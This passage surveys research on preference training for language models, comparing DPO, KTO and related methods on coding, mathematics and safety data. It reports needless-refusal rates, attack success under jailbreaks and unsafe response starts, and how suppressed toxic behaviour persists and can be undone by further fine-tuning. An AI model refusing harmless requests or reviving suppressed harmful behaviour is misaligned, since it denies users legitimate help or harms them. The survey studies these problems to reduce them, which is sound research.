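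The advantage is much smaller in the other two columns. It disappears with the 72B student and greedy decoding, where the original 72B model's mistakes gave 68.3% and smaller models' mistakes gave 68.1% to 68.6%. The source of the rejected programs therefore seems to affect mainly how reliably the student samples a good answer. The squeezing effect may contribute, since penalising programs that the student rarely writes concentrates its probability on what it already favours.

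Cai and colleagues also tested how much of a rejected program's content matters. They replaced the programs with gibberish of the same length, shuffled their tokens, or assigned them to the wrong problems. The table gives each student's sampled accuracy, using a good smaller source for the rejected programs.

| Rejected text | 7B student | 14B | 32B | 72B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (fine-tuning on chosen) | 56.3% | 60.9% | 64.5% | 65.0% |
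| Gibberish | 57.4% | 60.9% | 64.5% | 65.2% |
| Programs for other problems, shuffled | 57.9% | 61.7% | 65.2% | 65.7% |
| Programs for other problems | 58.6% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 66.4% |
| Programs for the same problem | 58.5% | 62.6% | 65.5% | 67.5% |

Much of the benefit did not depend on whether the rejected program attempted the same problem, and for the 7B student none of it depended on this. DPO may therefore teach the student to avoid general features of weak code as well as particular bugs. That could be a drawback in other settings. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work which found that, in safety training, pairs written by several different models can teach superficial shortcuts.

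### Likelihood under the reference model

The reference model is the student before DPO, so the student's own mistakes are more probable under it than other models' mistakes. For the 14B student, the typical token in its own rejected programs had a probability of 0.92, compared with 0.75 for the 3B model's programs and 0.68 for the 0.5B model's. At every student size, sources whose programs were less likely under the reference model tended to give better results, but each comparison includes only five to eight sources.

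Cai and colleagues ran a controlled experiment to separate the effect of likelihood from that of the choice of source. Each source generated eight programs per problem, from which they picked one with low likelihood, one at random and one with high likelihood. They kept a problem only if all three programs ran to completion, passed the same fraction of tests and differed in length by at most 32 tokens. This left 20,136 problems for the 14B student.

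| Source | Low likelihood | Random | High likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5B model | 63.3% | 63.1% | 62.8% |
| 1.5B model | 63.1% | 62.4% | 61.9% |
| 3B model | 63.1% | 62.9% | 62.7% |
| 7B model | 62.1% | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Original 14B model | 59.9% | 59.4% | 59.5% |

Students trained on low-likelihood programs outscored those trained on high-likelihood ones for all five sources, by 0.5 to 1.3 points. But likelihood explains only a small part of the advantage of smaller models. The low-likelihood programs from the original 14B model had the same per-token probability as the randomly chosen programs from the 3B model. Students trained on the 14B model's programs scored 59.9%, though, compared with 62.9% for those trained on the 3B model's.

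Likelihood displacement doesn't explain the rest of the difference. The chosen responses lost more log-likelihood when the rejected programs came from the 3B model (10.2) than when they came from the student (6.8), yet training on the 3B model's programs produced the better student. Reward calibration, which rebalances the two halves of the DPO gradient, didn't remove the difference.

### Why near-misses can help or hurt

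Cai and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that should return the largest number in a list. The correct program is `max(xs)`. One wrong program is `min(xs)`. Another is `max(0, max(xs))`, which fails only when every number is negative.

Suppose the model represents each program by two numbers, one for choosing the maximum over the minimum and one for the unwanted limit at zero. The correct program is $(1,0)$ and the wrong ones are $(-1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. DPO moves the model along the difference between the chosen and the rejected response:

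$$(1,0)-(-1,0)=(2,0),\qquad (1,0)-(1,1)=(0,-1)$$

Training against the crude mistake strengthens the main idea of the solution, while training against the near-miss corrects only the rare error and leaves the main idea unchanged. Which is more useful depends on what the model still gets wrong. The near-miss is the better sample for a model that already picks the maximum reliably, but a poor one for a model that doesn't.

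The two studies also measure different properties. The mistakes Di and colleagues used were convincing to a reward model, while the ones that worked badly for Cai and colleagues were probable under the model in training. Reverse GRPO produces text that a judge finds plausible but that the target model might seldom write, so the two results can both hold. Both studies found that ordinary wrong answers, probably the target model's own in Di and colleagues' case, make poor rejected samples for DPO. Cai and colleagues' gibberish results also fit Likra's, where the model learned more from wrong options for the same question than from unrelated text. Settling the matter would require sorting wrong answers by both plausibility and likelihood and training on each combination.

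Other work defines a hard rejected response by its reward. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) argues that better rejected responses keep the DPO gradient informative, because DPO gives little weight to pairs that the model already separates well. The paper applies this to choosing prompts, since clearer instructions improve the worst responses as well as the best. But all pairs start with the same weight, so easy pairs lose influence only as training proceeds.

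*HPS* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) samples one rejected response per prompt with probability proportional to $e^{\gamma r}$, where $r$ is the response's reward. With $\gamma=1$ and rewards of 3, 2 and 0, the probabilities are about 71%, 26% and 4%. The method raises $\gamma$ from −5 to 5 during training, so that training starts with easy, low-reward rejected responses. On HH-RLHF, the average margin between preferred and rejected responses was 2.72, compared with 0.35 for DPO, but a separate reward model scored the two methods' answers almost the same (0.430 and 0.431). Zou and colleagues take the wider margin as a sign of fewer harmful answers, but a margin can also widen when both responses become less likely. In a more direct comparison, a judge model preferred the *HPS* answers 59% of the time and DPO's 14%.

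### Correct steps inside wrong answers

Long solutions with a wrong final answer can contain a lot of good reasoning. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 19,000 solutions with wrong final answers from a dataset of R1's reasoning. They trained another copy on 19,000 correct solutions to the same problems.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
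| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Wrong solutions | 41.7% | 34.0% |
| Correct solutions | 52.8% | 39.4% |

Imitating wrong solutions gave about three quarters of the benefit of imitating correct ones. The benefit probably came from R1's habits of checking its work and trying other approaches, which the starting model could learn even from a failed attempt, rather than from the mistakes themselves. A model that already reasons well has less to gain, and in Di and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on wrong answers after RL made all three models slightly worse.

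Any method that penalises a whole response for an arithmetic slip also discourages the checking that might have caught it. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that in 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B, 49.9% of the steps in wrong answers were correct, and 18.2% of the steps in correct answers were wrong. *CAPO* (2025) gives an example of two wrong answers that receive the same penalty, although one makes an off-by-one error at the very end and the other uses an irrelevant method from the start.

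Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, located the first error in each of 3,000 wrong answers. In 88% of the answers, at least one correct step came before the error, and on average the first 34% of the steps were correct. In the much longer solutions examined in *InT* (2026), more than 60% of first errors came after the 50th step.

Liu, Yu and colleagues also restarted wrong answers from just before the first error. On 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, all 32 of the model's original attempts had failed, but a restart reached the correct answer. The comparison favors restarts, because the model got 32 new attempts from each correct beginning, up to 1,024 per problem. It might also have solved some of those problems with 1,024 attempts from scratch.

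### Penalising only the faulty steps

Yang and colleagues soften the penalty on good steps in wrong answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a process reward model, which scores individual steps, evaluate each step of a wrong answer. If both label a step correct, the method multiplies its penalty by a factor $\beta$ between −1 and 1. A factor of 0.5 halves the penalty, and a negative factor turns it into a reward.

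They applied this to a 14B model distilled from R1. The model initially averaged 66.1% on three mathematics benchmarks and one coding benchmark. Training with a uniform penalty raised the average to 67.4%, and halving the penalty on correct steps raised it to 68.5%. Moderate values of $\beta$ worked best.

VPPO, a method from Liu, Yu and colleagues, uses a process reward model only to find the first error in an answer. Every token before the error gets a value of $\alpha$, every token after it gets 0, and every token of a correct answer gets 1. Training then subtracts the average value over all the answers to the problem. Suppose a model writes four answers of equal length, the first third of each wrong answer is sound, and $\alpha=0.5$.

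| Part of the answer | Ordinary reward, one of four correct | VPPO, one of four correct | Ordinary reward, none correct | VPPO, none correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | +0.75 | +0.63 | none | none |
| Wrong answer, before the error | −0.25 | +0.13 | 0 | +0.33 |
| Wrong answer, from the error on | −0.25 | −0.38 | 0 | −0.17 |

When every answer is wrong, an ordinary reward provides no signal, but VPPO can still learn from where each answer failed. It also avoids encouraging opening steps in a correct answer while discouraging the same steps in a wrong one. Liu, Yu and colleagues report that it outperforms outcome-only rewards, whether the model gets one attempt or many. One risk is that a step can count as sound without being useful, such as one that restates the problem.

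Some methods also vary the penalty among bad steps. In medical reasoning, *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) penalises earlier errors exponentially more because later ones often follow from them. *My FAULT* (2026) trains agents in a simulated environment where some actions have no effect. It gave these wasted steps 3.67 times an even share of the blame for a failure, compared with 0.48 times under GRPO. All these methods need a judge that can tell good steps from bad ones, whereas an ordinary penalty needs only the final answer.

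### More rejected responses for each prompt

When good rejected responses are hard to find, a developer can use a larger number of weaker ones. *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment* (Liu, Song et al., 2024) paired each human- or AI-written target answer with up to 16 rejected answers that the model wrote itself. An embedding model, which measures similarity of meaning, picked answers that differed from the target, so no one had to label them as bad.

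| Training | UltraChat, MT-Bench score | Nectar, MT-Bench score | HH-RLHF, win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning only | 5.90 | 6.78 | 40.0% |
| DPO on labelled pairs | 6.64 | 7.22 | 80.7% |
| Self-Contrast, 1 rejected | 6.75 | 7.28 | 82.3% |
| Self-Contrast, 8 rejected | 6.88 | 7.39 | 83.7% |
| Self-Contrast, 16 rejected | 6.87 | 7.41 | 85.5% |

Each additional rejected response helps less, as the paper's theory predicts. Suppose the gradient from a chosen response has a variance of 1, the gradient from a rejected one has a variance of 9, and the two are independent. The variance is 10 for one ordinary pair, and $1+9/m$ for one chosen response with $m$ rejected ones. Eight rejected responses therefore reduce the variance as much as averaging about 4.7 ordinary pairs, and 16 reduce it as much as averaging 6.4. The limit is 10 pairs, because the noise from the single chosen response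 remains. Using eight rejected responses also means training on eight times as many pairs, which may account for some of the improvement.

Answers very different from the target were more often truly worse, but a filter that kept only the most different ones lowered the MT-Bench score, probably because many were irrelevant or too easy to reject. Keeping the least similar quarter worked well on the two general datasets.

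Contrary to what Cai and colleagues found, Liu, Song and colleagues believe that the model's own answers make better rejected samples than other models' answers. Some of their labelled pairs also differed in the chosen responses, and they did not compare against smaller models. Their filter also removed the answers closest to the target, which are the most likely to be near-misses.

### The quality of chosen and rejected responses

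*What Matters in Data for DPO?* explains why the chosen responses might matter more. If the chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

When $\beta=1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, DPO learns $\pi_w$, the distribution of chosen responses. To see the effect of changing the chosen or rejected responses, suppose the reference model's answers are 20% excellent, 50% fair and 30% poor.

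| Chosen responses (excellent, fair, poor) | Rejected responses | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60%, 35%, 5% | 20%, 50%, 30% | 60%, 35%, 5% |
| 60%, 35%, 5% | 10%, 30%, 60% | 66%, 32%, 1% |
| 80%, 18%, 2% | 20%, 50%, 30% | 80%, 18%, 2% |

The paper's experiments varied the chosen and rejected responses separately. Improving the chosen responses helped even when the quality gap between the two stayed the same.

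Cai and colleagues changed only the rejected programs and moved the 7B student's score by nearly 6 points, so this is not a general rule. The formula describes a model trained all the way to the minimum, whereas they trained for one epoch. At a typical $\beta$ of 0.1, the formula also raises the ratio to the tenth power, making the result far more sensitive to both distributions. All their rejected programs were wrong, so a quality score based only on correctness would have been the same for each.

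## Whether separate learning generalises or protects differently

Many of the differences between methods so far have come from their data. Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that approval and rejection also differ in kind, and that developers should mainly teach models what people reject. If Cheng is right, a model trained on rejection should avoid a wider range of bad outputs than one trained on comparisons, and should flatter users less.

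### Cheng's case for prohibitions

Which of two answers is better depends on accuracy, tone, length and much else, and the importance of each depends on who is asking and why. A beginner and an expert may need different levels of detail. Cheng concludes that no finite set of comparisons can capture such preferences. Prohibitions are supposed to be simpler because a response either does or doesn't contain malware, private data or a false claim, and one can check for each separately.

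Prohibitions also accumulate. Each one removes some responses from the allowed set and never readmits any, so Cheng expects that nearly all the remaining responses will be acceptable after enough prohibitions. Comparisons don't accumulate this way, because raters may prefer A to B in one context and B to A in another.

Cheng explains sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in the same way. Raters often favour answers that agree with them, so a reward model trained on their comparisons learns to reward agreement. More comparisons of the same kind would carry the same bias, but Cheng argues that a list of prohibitions would not.

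Cheng's position paper has no experiments of its own and cites the results of NSR, D2O, NPO and KTO as support. Cheng concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to define by what to avoid, and therefore proposes prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency, and preference learning for everything else.

### Weak points in the argument

A model that refuses every request breaks none of these prohibitions, and adding more like them doesn't change that. Cheng could add a rule against refusing legitimate requests, but it would conflict with the others whenever it is unclear whether a request is legitimate. Judging legitimacy depends on context, which is also what makes preferences hard to specify.

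Many harms also depend on context. *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a Llama model that was trained to avoid harmful answers and then tested under attack on 240 questions from 16 risk categories. Many of its failures involved implicit harms such as bias, or requests whose harmfulness depends on purpose or policy. For example, advice on building a chemical sprayer may be harmless or dangerous depending on its intended use.

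Approvals can be as easy to check as rejections. A program that marks one mathematical answer wrong can just as easily mark another right. Users also sometimes give a thumbs-down because a chatbot corrected them, and training on those rejections teaches it to agree. Cheng's reasoning supports using labels that someone can verify, whether negative or positive.

Cheng also draws on Karl Popper's point that one counterexample refutes a universal claim, while no number of confirming cases proves it. Although one bad answer refutes the claim that a model is always safe, as a training signal it rules out only a single text. Cheng writes that an "undesirable" label excludes a whole region of responses, but the size of that region depends on how the network generalises, which only experiments can settle.

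The methods that Cheng cites also use positive information, which D2O gets from moral instructions and NSR gets from the model's existing knowledge. Cheng reads KTO's weights as a recognition that rejections carry more information, but Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving accepted samples at least as much total weight as rejected ones. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023), which Cheng also cites, used gradient ascent on harmful answers. The rate of harmful answers fell almost to zero, even on harmful prompts outside the training data, but the model answered those prompts with nonsense. The paper considers this the best one can expect without examples of helpful text.

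Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 method, also fits Cheng's argument poorly, because it trains on comparisons. It starts from written principles, many of them prohibitions, but in its reinforcement learning stage a model picks which of two responses better fits a principle, and a preference model is trained on those choices. Cheng attributes Claude's lower sycophancy to this method, but Claude differs from other companies' models in many other ways, so comparing products can't isolate the cause. A proper test would train one model on rejected samples and another on pairs from the same raters, then measure how often each agrees with a user's false claim. Cheng doesn't cite such a test, and the matched comparisons of DPO with separate-term losses described next don't measure sycophancy.

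Cheng proposes testing whether more capable models, knowing more about what to leave out, give shorter, denser and less sycophantic answers. Training on the preferences of raters who like concise answers would produce the same pattern, so this test could not distinguish between the two explanations.

### Harmful questions outside the training data

Zhang, Yang and colleagues also ran one of the closest comparisons of separate and joint training. They used several methods to train Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful questions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, plus 1,000 ordinary conversations to preserve general ability. They then tested the models on 100 other harmful questions.

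Safe Unlearning, the paper's separate-term method, adds an NPO-type penalty on the harmful answer to ordinary likelihood training on both the refusal and the ordinary conversations. The paper's version of DPO also includes the ordinary conversations. In the table, attack success is averaged over the plain questions and five kinds of attack, and needless refusals are measured on 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous.

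| Training | Mistral, attack success | Mistral, needless refusals | Llama, attack success | Llama, needless refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary conversations only | 81.2% | 2.8% | 70.6% | 4.0% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 62.1% | 5.6% | 62.4% | 4.4% |
| DPO, large $\beta$ | 16.0% | 17.6% | 26.7% | 8.8% |
| DPO, small $\beta$ | 4.4% | 24.4% | 2.7% | 35.6% |
| Safe Unlearning | 6.3% | 7.2% | 3.5% | 29.6% |

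Learning from harmful answers protected the models far better than learning from refusals alone. But DPO with a small $\beta$ protected them about as well as Safe Unlearning. On the training questions, the attack success rates were 3.0% for DPO and 3.6% for Safe Unlearning with Mistral, and 1.4% and 3.5% with Llama. Both methods also generalised well to the new questions.

A small $\beta$ helps because it makes DPO's push against harmful answers, like NPO's, fade more slowly. The models with the lowest attack rates generally assigned the lowest probability to harmful answers. For harmful answers to the new questions, Mistral's perplexity was about 2 after fine-tuning on refusals, 40 after DPO with a large $\beta$, and in the hundreds of thousands or millions after the two strongest methods. How far training lowers the probability of harmful answers seems to matter more than whether the loss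 has a separate term for them.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute the transfer to similarity between harmful answers. Inside the network, harmful answers to different questions cluster apart from harmless ones, so training that makes some of them less likely makes the others less likely too. The same kind of overlap causes likelihood displacement, but here it is useful. The suppression also depended on context. For one harmful request outside the training data, the probability of opening the answer with "Here" fell from 23% to almost zero, while for a question about business etiquette in Japan it fell only from 93.4% to 92.8%.

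Needless refusals were less common with separate terms. Mistral refused 7.2% of the harmless questions after Safe Unlearning and 24.4% after equally protective DPO. With Llama, the gap was only 6 points, which could be chance with 250 questions. Safe Unlearning also has one more weight to tune, and DPO might have closed the gap with an intermediate $\beta$ or an added likelihood term for refusals.

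*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) makes it easier to see what each term contributes. Its method, DOOR, combines an NPO penalty on harmful answers with training to refuse, including after a response has begun unsafely. The table shows attack success rates. The "new questions" come from a benchmark the researchers did not train on.

| Training | Llama-3-8B, unsafe start | Llama-3-8B, new questions | Gemma-2-2B, unsafe start | Gemma-2-2B, new questions |
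| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.7% | 30.7% | 34.6% | 19.0% |
| Refusals only | 7.1% | 14.3% | 1.0% | 15.6% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 6.0% | 14.8% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 0.9% | 10.6% |

Training on refusals accounted for nearly all of the protection after an unsafe start. The penalty on harmful answers added little there, but it lowered attack success on new questions by 5 points with both models. After an unsafe start, DPO performed more like NPO alone than like refusal training. It even made refusals less likely than in the original model, as likelihood displacement would predict. A separate term for approval was therefore at least as valuable as one for rejection.

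The comparison may be unfair to DPO. All the methods were trained for 10 epochs at the same learning rate, but with $\beta$ set to 0.5, the weight on DPO's gradient for a pair of responses falls to about 0.01% of its starting value once the gap in log-likelihood between them has widened by 20. Zhang, Yang and colleagues' results suggest that a much smaller $\beta$ would have worked better. DOOR's advantage also did not hold consistently in multi-turn conversations. With Llama, attacks succeeded 48.9% of the time after DOOR training and 52.1% after DPO, but with Gemma the rates were 52.5% and 44.6%.

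*Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) reports less encouraging results for lists of bad examples. Unlearning a list of harmful answers reduced attack success on the listed questions to nearly zero, but the model remained much more vulnerable to disguised requests than to the listed questions. DPO typically reduced attack success to 5–10%. The paper's own method reverses Cheng's recommendation by specifying a domain of permitted uses and making the model forget everything else. This protects better against disguised requests but also removes harmless abilities outside that domain.

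### Other languages and dialects

Most safety data is in English, so other languages offer a natural test of generalisation. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) found that joint training with DPO on English data alone made several multilingual models less toxic in other languages. The paper attributes this to parts of the network that promote toxicity in more than one language. It did not test KTO or other separate-term losses.

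Two later studies compared DPO with KTO. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, translated 100 safety pairs into six languages and trained every method on the same 700 pairs. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, trained on four languages and tested on ten. The table gives attack success rates on MultiJail, a multilingual safety benchmark. For the second study, the rates are averages over the six languages not used in training.

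| Study and model | Before | DPO | KTO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhao, Hu and colleagues, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 31.9% | 14.7% | 18.6% |
| Zhao, Hu and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B | 11.0% | 10.6% | 10.4% |
| Qin and colleagues, Qwen-3-8B | 27.0% | 26.0% | 25.2% |
| Qin and colleagues, LLaMA-3-8B | 28.9% | 11.9% | 9.9% |

Neither loss is consistently better. KTO's lead in the last row comes mostly from Swahili, where the attack rate was 43.8% after KTO and 53.3% after DPO. On Qin and colleagues' other benchmark, the Swahili rate was 37.2% after KTO and 68.2% after DPO, while the average over the other five new languages was 1.8% for both. KTO's separate terms probably don't explain the difference in Swahili, because rDPO, a pairwise loss designed for noisy labels, had even lower rates there, 29.5% on the first benchmark and 28.4% on the second.

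The extra safety in Swahili also came with a drop in general knowledge. On a multilingual knowledge test, LLaMA-3-8B scored 48.2% before training, 41.5% after DPO, 33.8% after KTO and 22.9% after rDPO. The three methods may therefore differ mainly in how much they disturb the model at a given setting. Comparing them at equal knowledge scores would be more informative than comparing them at one setting each.

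The clearest evidence that data matters more than the loss comes from a study of Singlish, the English creole of Singapore. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama variant on safe responses, then trained it further with DPO or KTO. Each toxic prompt came with a refusal and an unsafe response. Each harmless prompt came with only a good response, so only KTO could use it. The last column shows results on ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups that tests transfer beyond Singlish.

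| Training after fine-tuning | Needless refusals | Toxic responses on ToxiGen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.2% | 9.8% |
| DPO, toxic prompts only | 24.0% | 5.5% |
| KTO, toxic prompts only | 30.6% | 4.5% |
| KTO, toxic and harmless prompts | 1.0% | 5.9% |

On the same data, KTO caused somewhat more needless refusals than DPO and transferred slightly better. Also training KTO on good responses to harmless prompts removed nearly all the needless refusals but worsened its ToxiGen result by 1.4 points. Lim and colleagues present this as an advantage of KTO, and it is a practical one because KTO can use such data directly. But a developer can also combine DPO with ordinary likelihood training on the harmless prompts, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues did with ordinary conversations. Lim and colleagues did not test this combination.

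Their toxicity results on Singlish itself are harder to interpret. After fine-tuning and KTO on all the data, the model refused 99.6% of toxic prompts, yet a classifier labelled 8.7% of its responses toxic. These figures add up to more than 100%, so at least 8.3% of the responses counted as both refusals and toxic. Many of those are probably classifier errors.

Success on the training data is weak evidence that a model will behave safely on new prompts. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes safety training for a small Brazilian Portuguese model. In one attempt, DPO separated the chosen and rejected responses almost perfectly, but the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests. The paper attributes this to a small dataset and the model's strong existing tendency to comply. Studies that report only preference margins could miss such a failure.

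### Whether suppressed behaviour stays in the network

A model may stop producing something without losing the ability to produce it. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for this in GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. They found components that make toxic words more likely when active. They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, which lowered its toxicity score on difficult prompts from 0.453 to 0.208.

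DPO had barely changed the toxic components. Many tiny changes elsewhere in the network together kept them from becoming active. When Lee and colleagues made seven of the components easier to activate, the score returned to 0.458, while perplexity on ordinary text stayed the same. They describe DPO as bypassing toxicity instead of removing it.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) later found that this account was incomplete. Setting the toxic components of several pre-DPO models to their post-DPO activity levels reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. Most of DPO's effect therefore comes from other parts of the network, but the toxic components are still there after DPO.

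Lee and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the reference model causes this pattern, since it favours small changes spread over many parameters. If they are right, separate-term methods with a similar penalty should also bypass bad behaviour more than they remove it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues describe their strongest methods as removing harmful knowledge, but their evidence is that harmful answers became extremely improbable, which could also result from a bypass. An anti-expert can only bypass bad behaviour, because the main model doesn't change at all.

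The practical question is whether bad behaviour returns when someone trains the model further. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which further training on as few as 100 examples undid safety training. The comparisons described here of DPO with KTO, DOOR or Safe Unlearning don't include tests after further fine-tuning, so they don't show which kind of training gives longer-lasting protection. A fair test would start with two models that have equal attack success rates, one trained with joint pairs and one with separate terms, then fine-tune both on the same ordinary data and track how quickly those rates rise.

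### Protection later in a response

Safety training tends to change the first few tokens of a response the most. A model that starts with "I can't" usually goes on to refuse, but one that has started to comply may continue. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared a safety-trained Llama model with its base version on harmful requests. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions fell from about 1.8 at the start of a response to about 0.5 later. Bach and colleagues attribute the drop to weaker training gradients at later positions.

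They then used the base model as an anti-expert. Wherever it gave a token a higher logit than the safety-trained model did, they subtracted a multiple of the difference:

$$\tilde z=z_{\text{safe}}-\alpha\,(z_{\text{base}}-z_{\text{safe}})$$

For those tokens, this is the contrastive formula that O'Brien and Lewis used for arithmetic. If a token has a logit of 2 in the safe model and 3 in the base model, its new logit is 1 when $\alpha=1$. The correction applies at every position, so it does not fade as the response goes on.

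This reduced attack success from 47.5% to 0.2% when responses had already begun unsafely. Most benchmark scores moved by about a point, although the score on ToxiGen fell from 53.3 to 48.6. The unsafe beginnings in the test were only four tokens long, and the published comparison includes no rate of needless refusals. Most of the tokens that the base model favoured were punctuation, formatting and common words, and the contrast works by moving the whole response away from the base model's style. This is hard to reconcile with Cheng's picture of discrete prohibitions.

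Running two models takes a lot of compute, so Bach and colleagues also trained the correction into the model itself, and report that this cut attack success by 48% to 98%. Protection later in a response therefore doesn't require a second model during generation. Zhao, Cai and colleagues also found that training alone can change later tokens, depending on the examples used. In their tests, DPO and NPO mainly changed the first few tokens, while training on examples of refusing after an unsafe start changed later ones too.

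Si, Li and colleagues (2026) found mixed results in a wider test of contrast, *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*. They applied ROSE, which subtracts the predictions a model makes under a prompt that invites bad behaviour. Each cell shows the rate without ROSE, then with it. The attack column covers one kind of automated attack.

| Model | Plain harmful requests refused | Attack success | MMLU |
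| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 67.5%, 82.5% | 78.0%, 18.0% | 55.6%, 52.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 98.5%, 99.0% | 39.5%, 30.5% | 23.7%, 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.5%, 83.0% | 58.0%, 14.0% | 45.4%, 28.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 88.0%, 70.0% | not tested | 63.8%, 48.8% |

ROSE protected against attacks, but it made the two newer models refuse fewer plain harmful requests and lowered their knowledge scores by 15 points or more. Si and colleagues suspect that a prompt rarely brings out unsafe answers from these models, which would leave ROSE little to subtract. They tested ROSE against existing attacks transferred to each model, so attacks designed against it might succeed more often. ROSE increased the time per answer on Llama-2-7B from 8.6 to 19.3 seconds.

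### The costs of stronger avoidance

Needless refusals are the most visible drawback, and training without rejected samples can also cause them. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, found that ordinary instruction tuning both lowered attack success and raised refusals of harmless prompts. Zhao, Cai and colleagues found that longer training often reduced needless refusals without weakening protection, so the trade-off is not fixed. DPO raised Llama's refusal rate on their test by 4.7 points over the original model, while DOOR left it almost unchanged. A version of DOOR that gave extra weight to the words that begin a refusal resisted attacks better but raised the refusal rate by 3.1 points.

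The usual remedy in these studies is to show the model more of what it should do. Lim and colleagues added good responses to harmless prompts. Zhang, Yang and colleagues recommend training on harmless questions that sound dangerous. This fits Cheng's concession that helpfulness is hard to specify by listing what to avoid, and it limits what a developer can achieve by collecting prohibitions.

Rejected samples also become scarce as a model gets safer. *How I Aligned Your Model* built its preference pairs only from harmful answers that the fine-tuned model itself had written. Across four categories of harmful prompt, it had about 208,000 fine-tuning examples but only 5,088 such pairs, because the model never complied with most of the prompts. Other researchers avoid this shortage by using a model without safety training to write the rejected responses. *QA-LIGN* (2025) did so for its DPO baseline,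 and notes that smaller training batches could make the model safer but less helpful on innocuous prompts.

Separate training can also damage the model's useful knowledge, although Zhang, Yang and colleagues found little sign of this. They wrote 100 harmless questions on subjects close to the harmful ones, such as how a city's water supply works. After Safe Unlearning, Llama gave detailed and useful answers to 97% of them and Mistral to 99%.

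The effect of separate learning on the variety of a model's answers is largely unknown. The matched safety comparisons report attack rates, refusals and benchmark scores, but not how varied the models' ordinary answers are. In mathematics, penalising mistakes preserved more variety than rewarding successes, but this result may not carry over to safety training. The model keeps writing new answers during mathematics training, while most safety training uses a fixed set of rejected responses. Liu, Sap and colleagues also found that using an anti-expert without an expert made text less varied.

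### Separate scores for help and harm

Safe RLHF, a method from Peking University, divides training by type of value rather than by approval and rejection. Raters judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Developers then train a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and the cost model described earlier on the harm judgements. Each model still learns from comparisons, so raters can prefer the same answer on both measures or a different one on each. This resembles the division of labour that Cheng proposes, but the reward model could still learn to favour agreement with the user.

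The language model then learns to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below zero:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]\le0$$

In practice, training maximises $r-\lambda C$, raising the weight $\lambda$ while the average cost is above zero and lowering it when the cost is below zero. The invented example below shows why a fixed weight is hard to choose.

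| Response | Reward | Cost | $r-\lambda C$, $\lambda=0.25$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full answer with a dangerous detail | 6 | +3 | 5.25 | 3 | 0 |
| Answer without the detail | 4 | −1 | 4.25 | 5 | 6 |
| Refusal | 0 | −4 | 1 | 4 | 8 |

A low weight on the cost favours the dangerous answer and a high one favours the refusal, so the constraint adjusts the weight in response to the model's behaviour. If the model gives dangerous answers, the cost is too high and the weight rises. If it refuses everything, the average cost is far below zero, so the weight falls and helpfulness counts for more. A penalty on rejected samples has no such mechanism to reduce it when the model becomes too cautious.

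However, the constraint applies only to the average cost, so a model can satisfy it and still give some harmful answers. In the example, a model that gives the dangerous answer 25% of the time and the safer answer 75% of the time has an average cost of zero, which meets the limit. Its average reward is 4.5, compared with 4 for always giving the safer answer, so the objective favours including the dangerous answers. Lowering the limit from zero to −1 would remove this incentive in the example, but in real use the right limit depends on how costs are spread across prompts.
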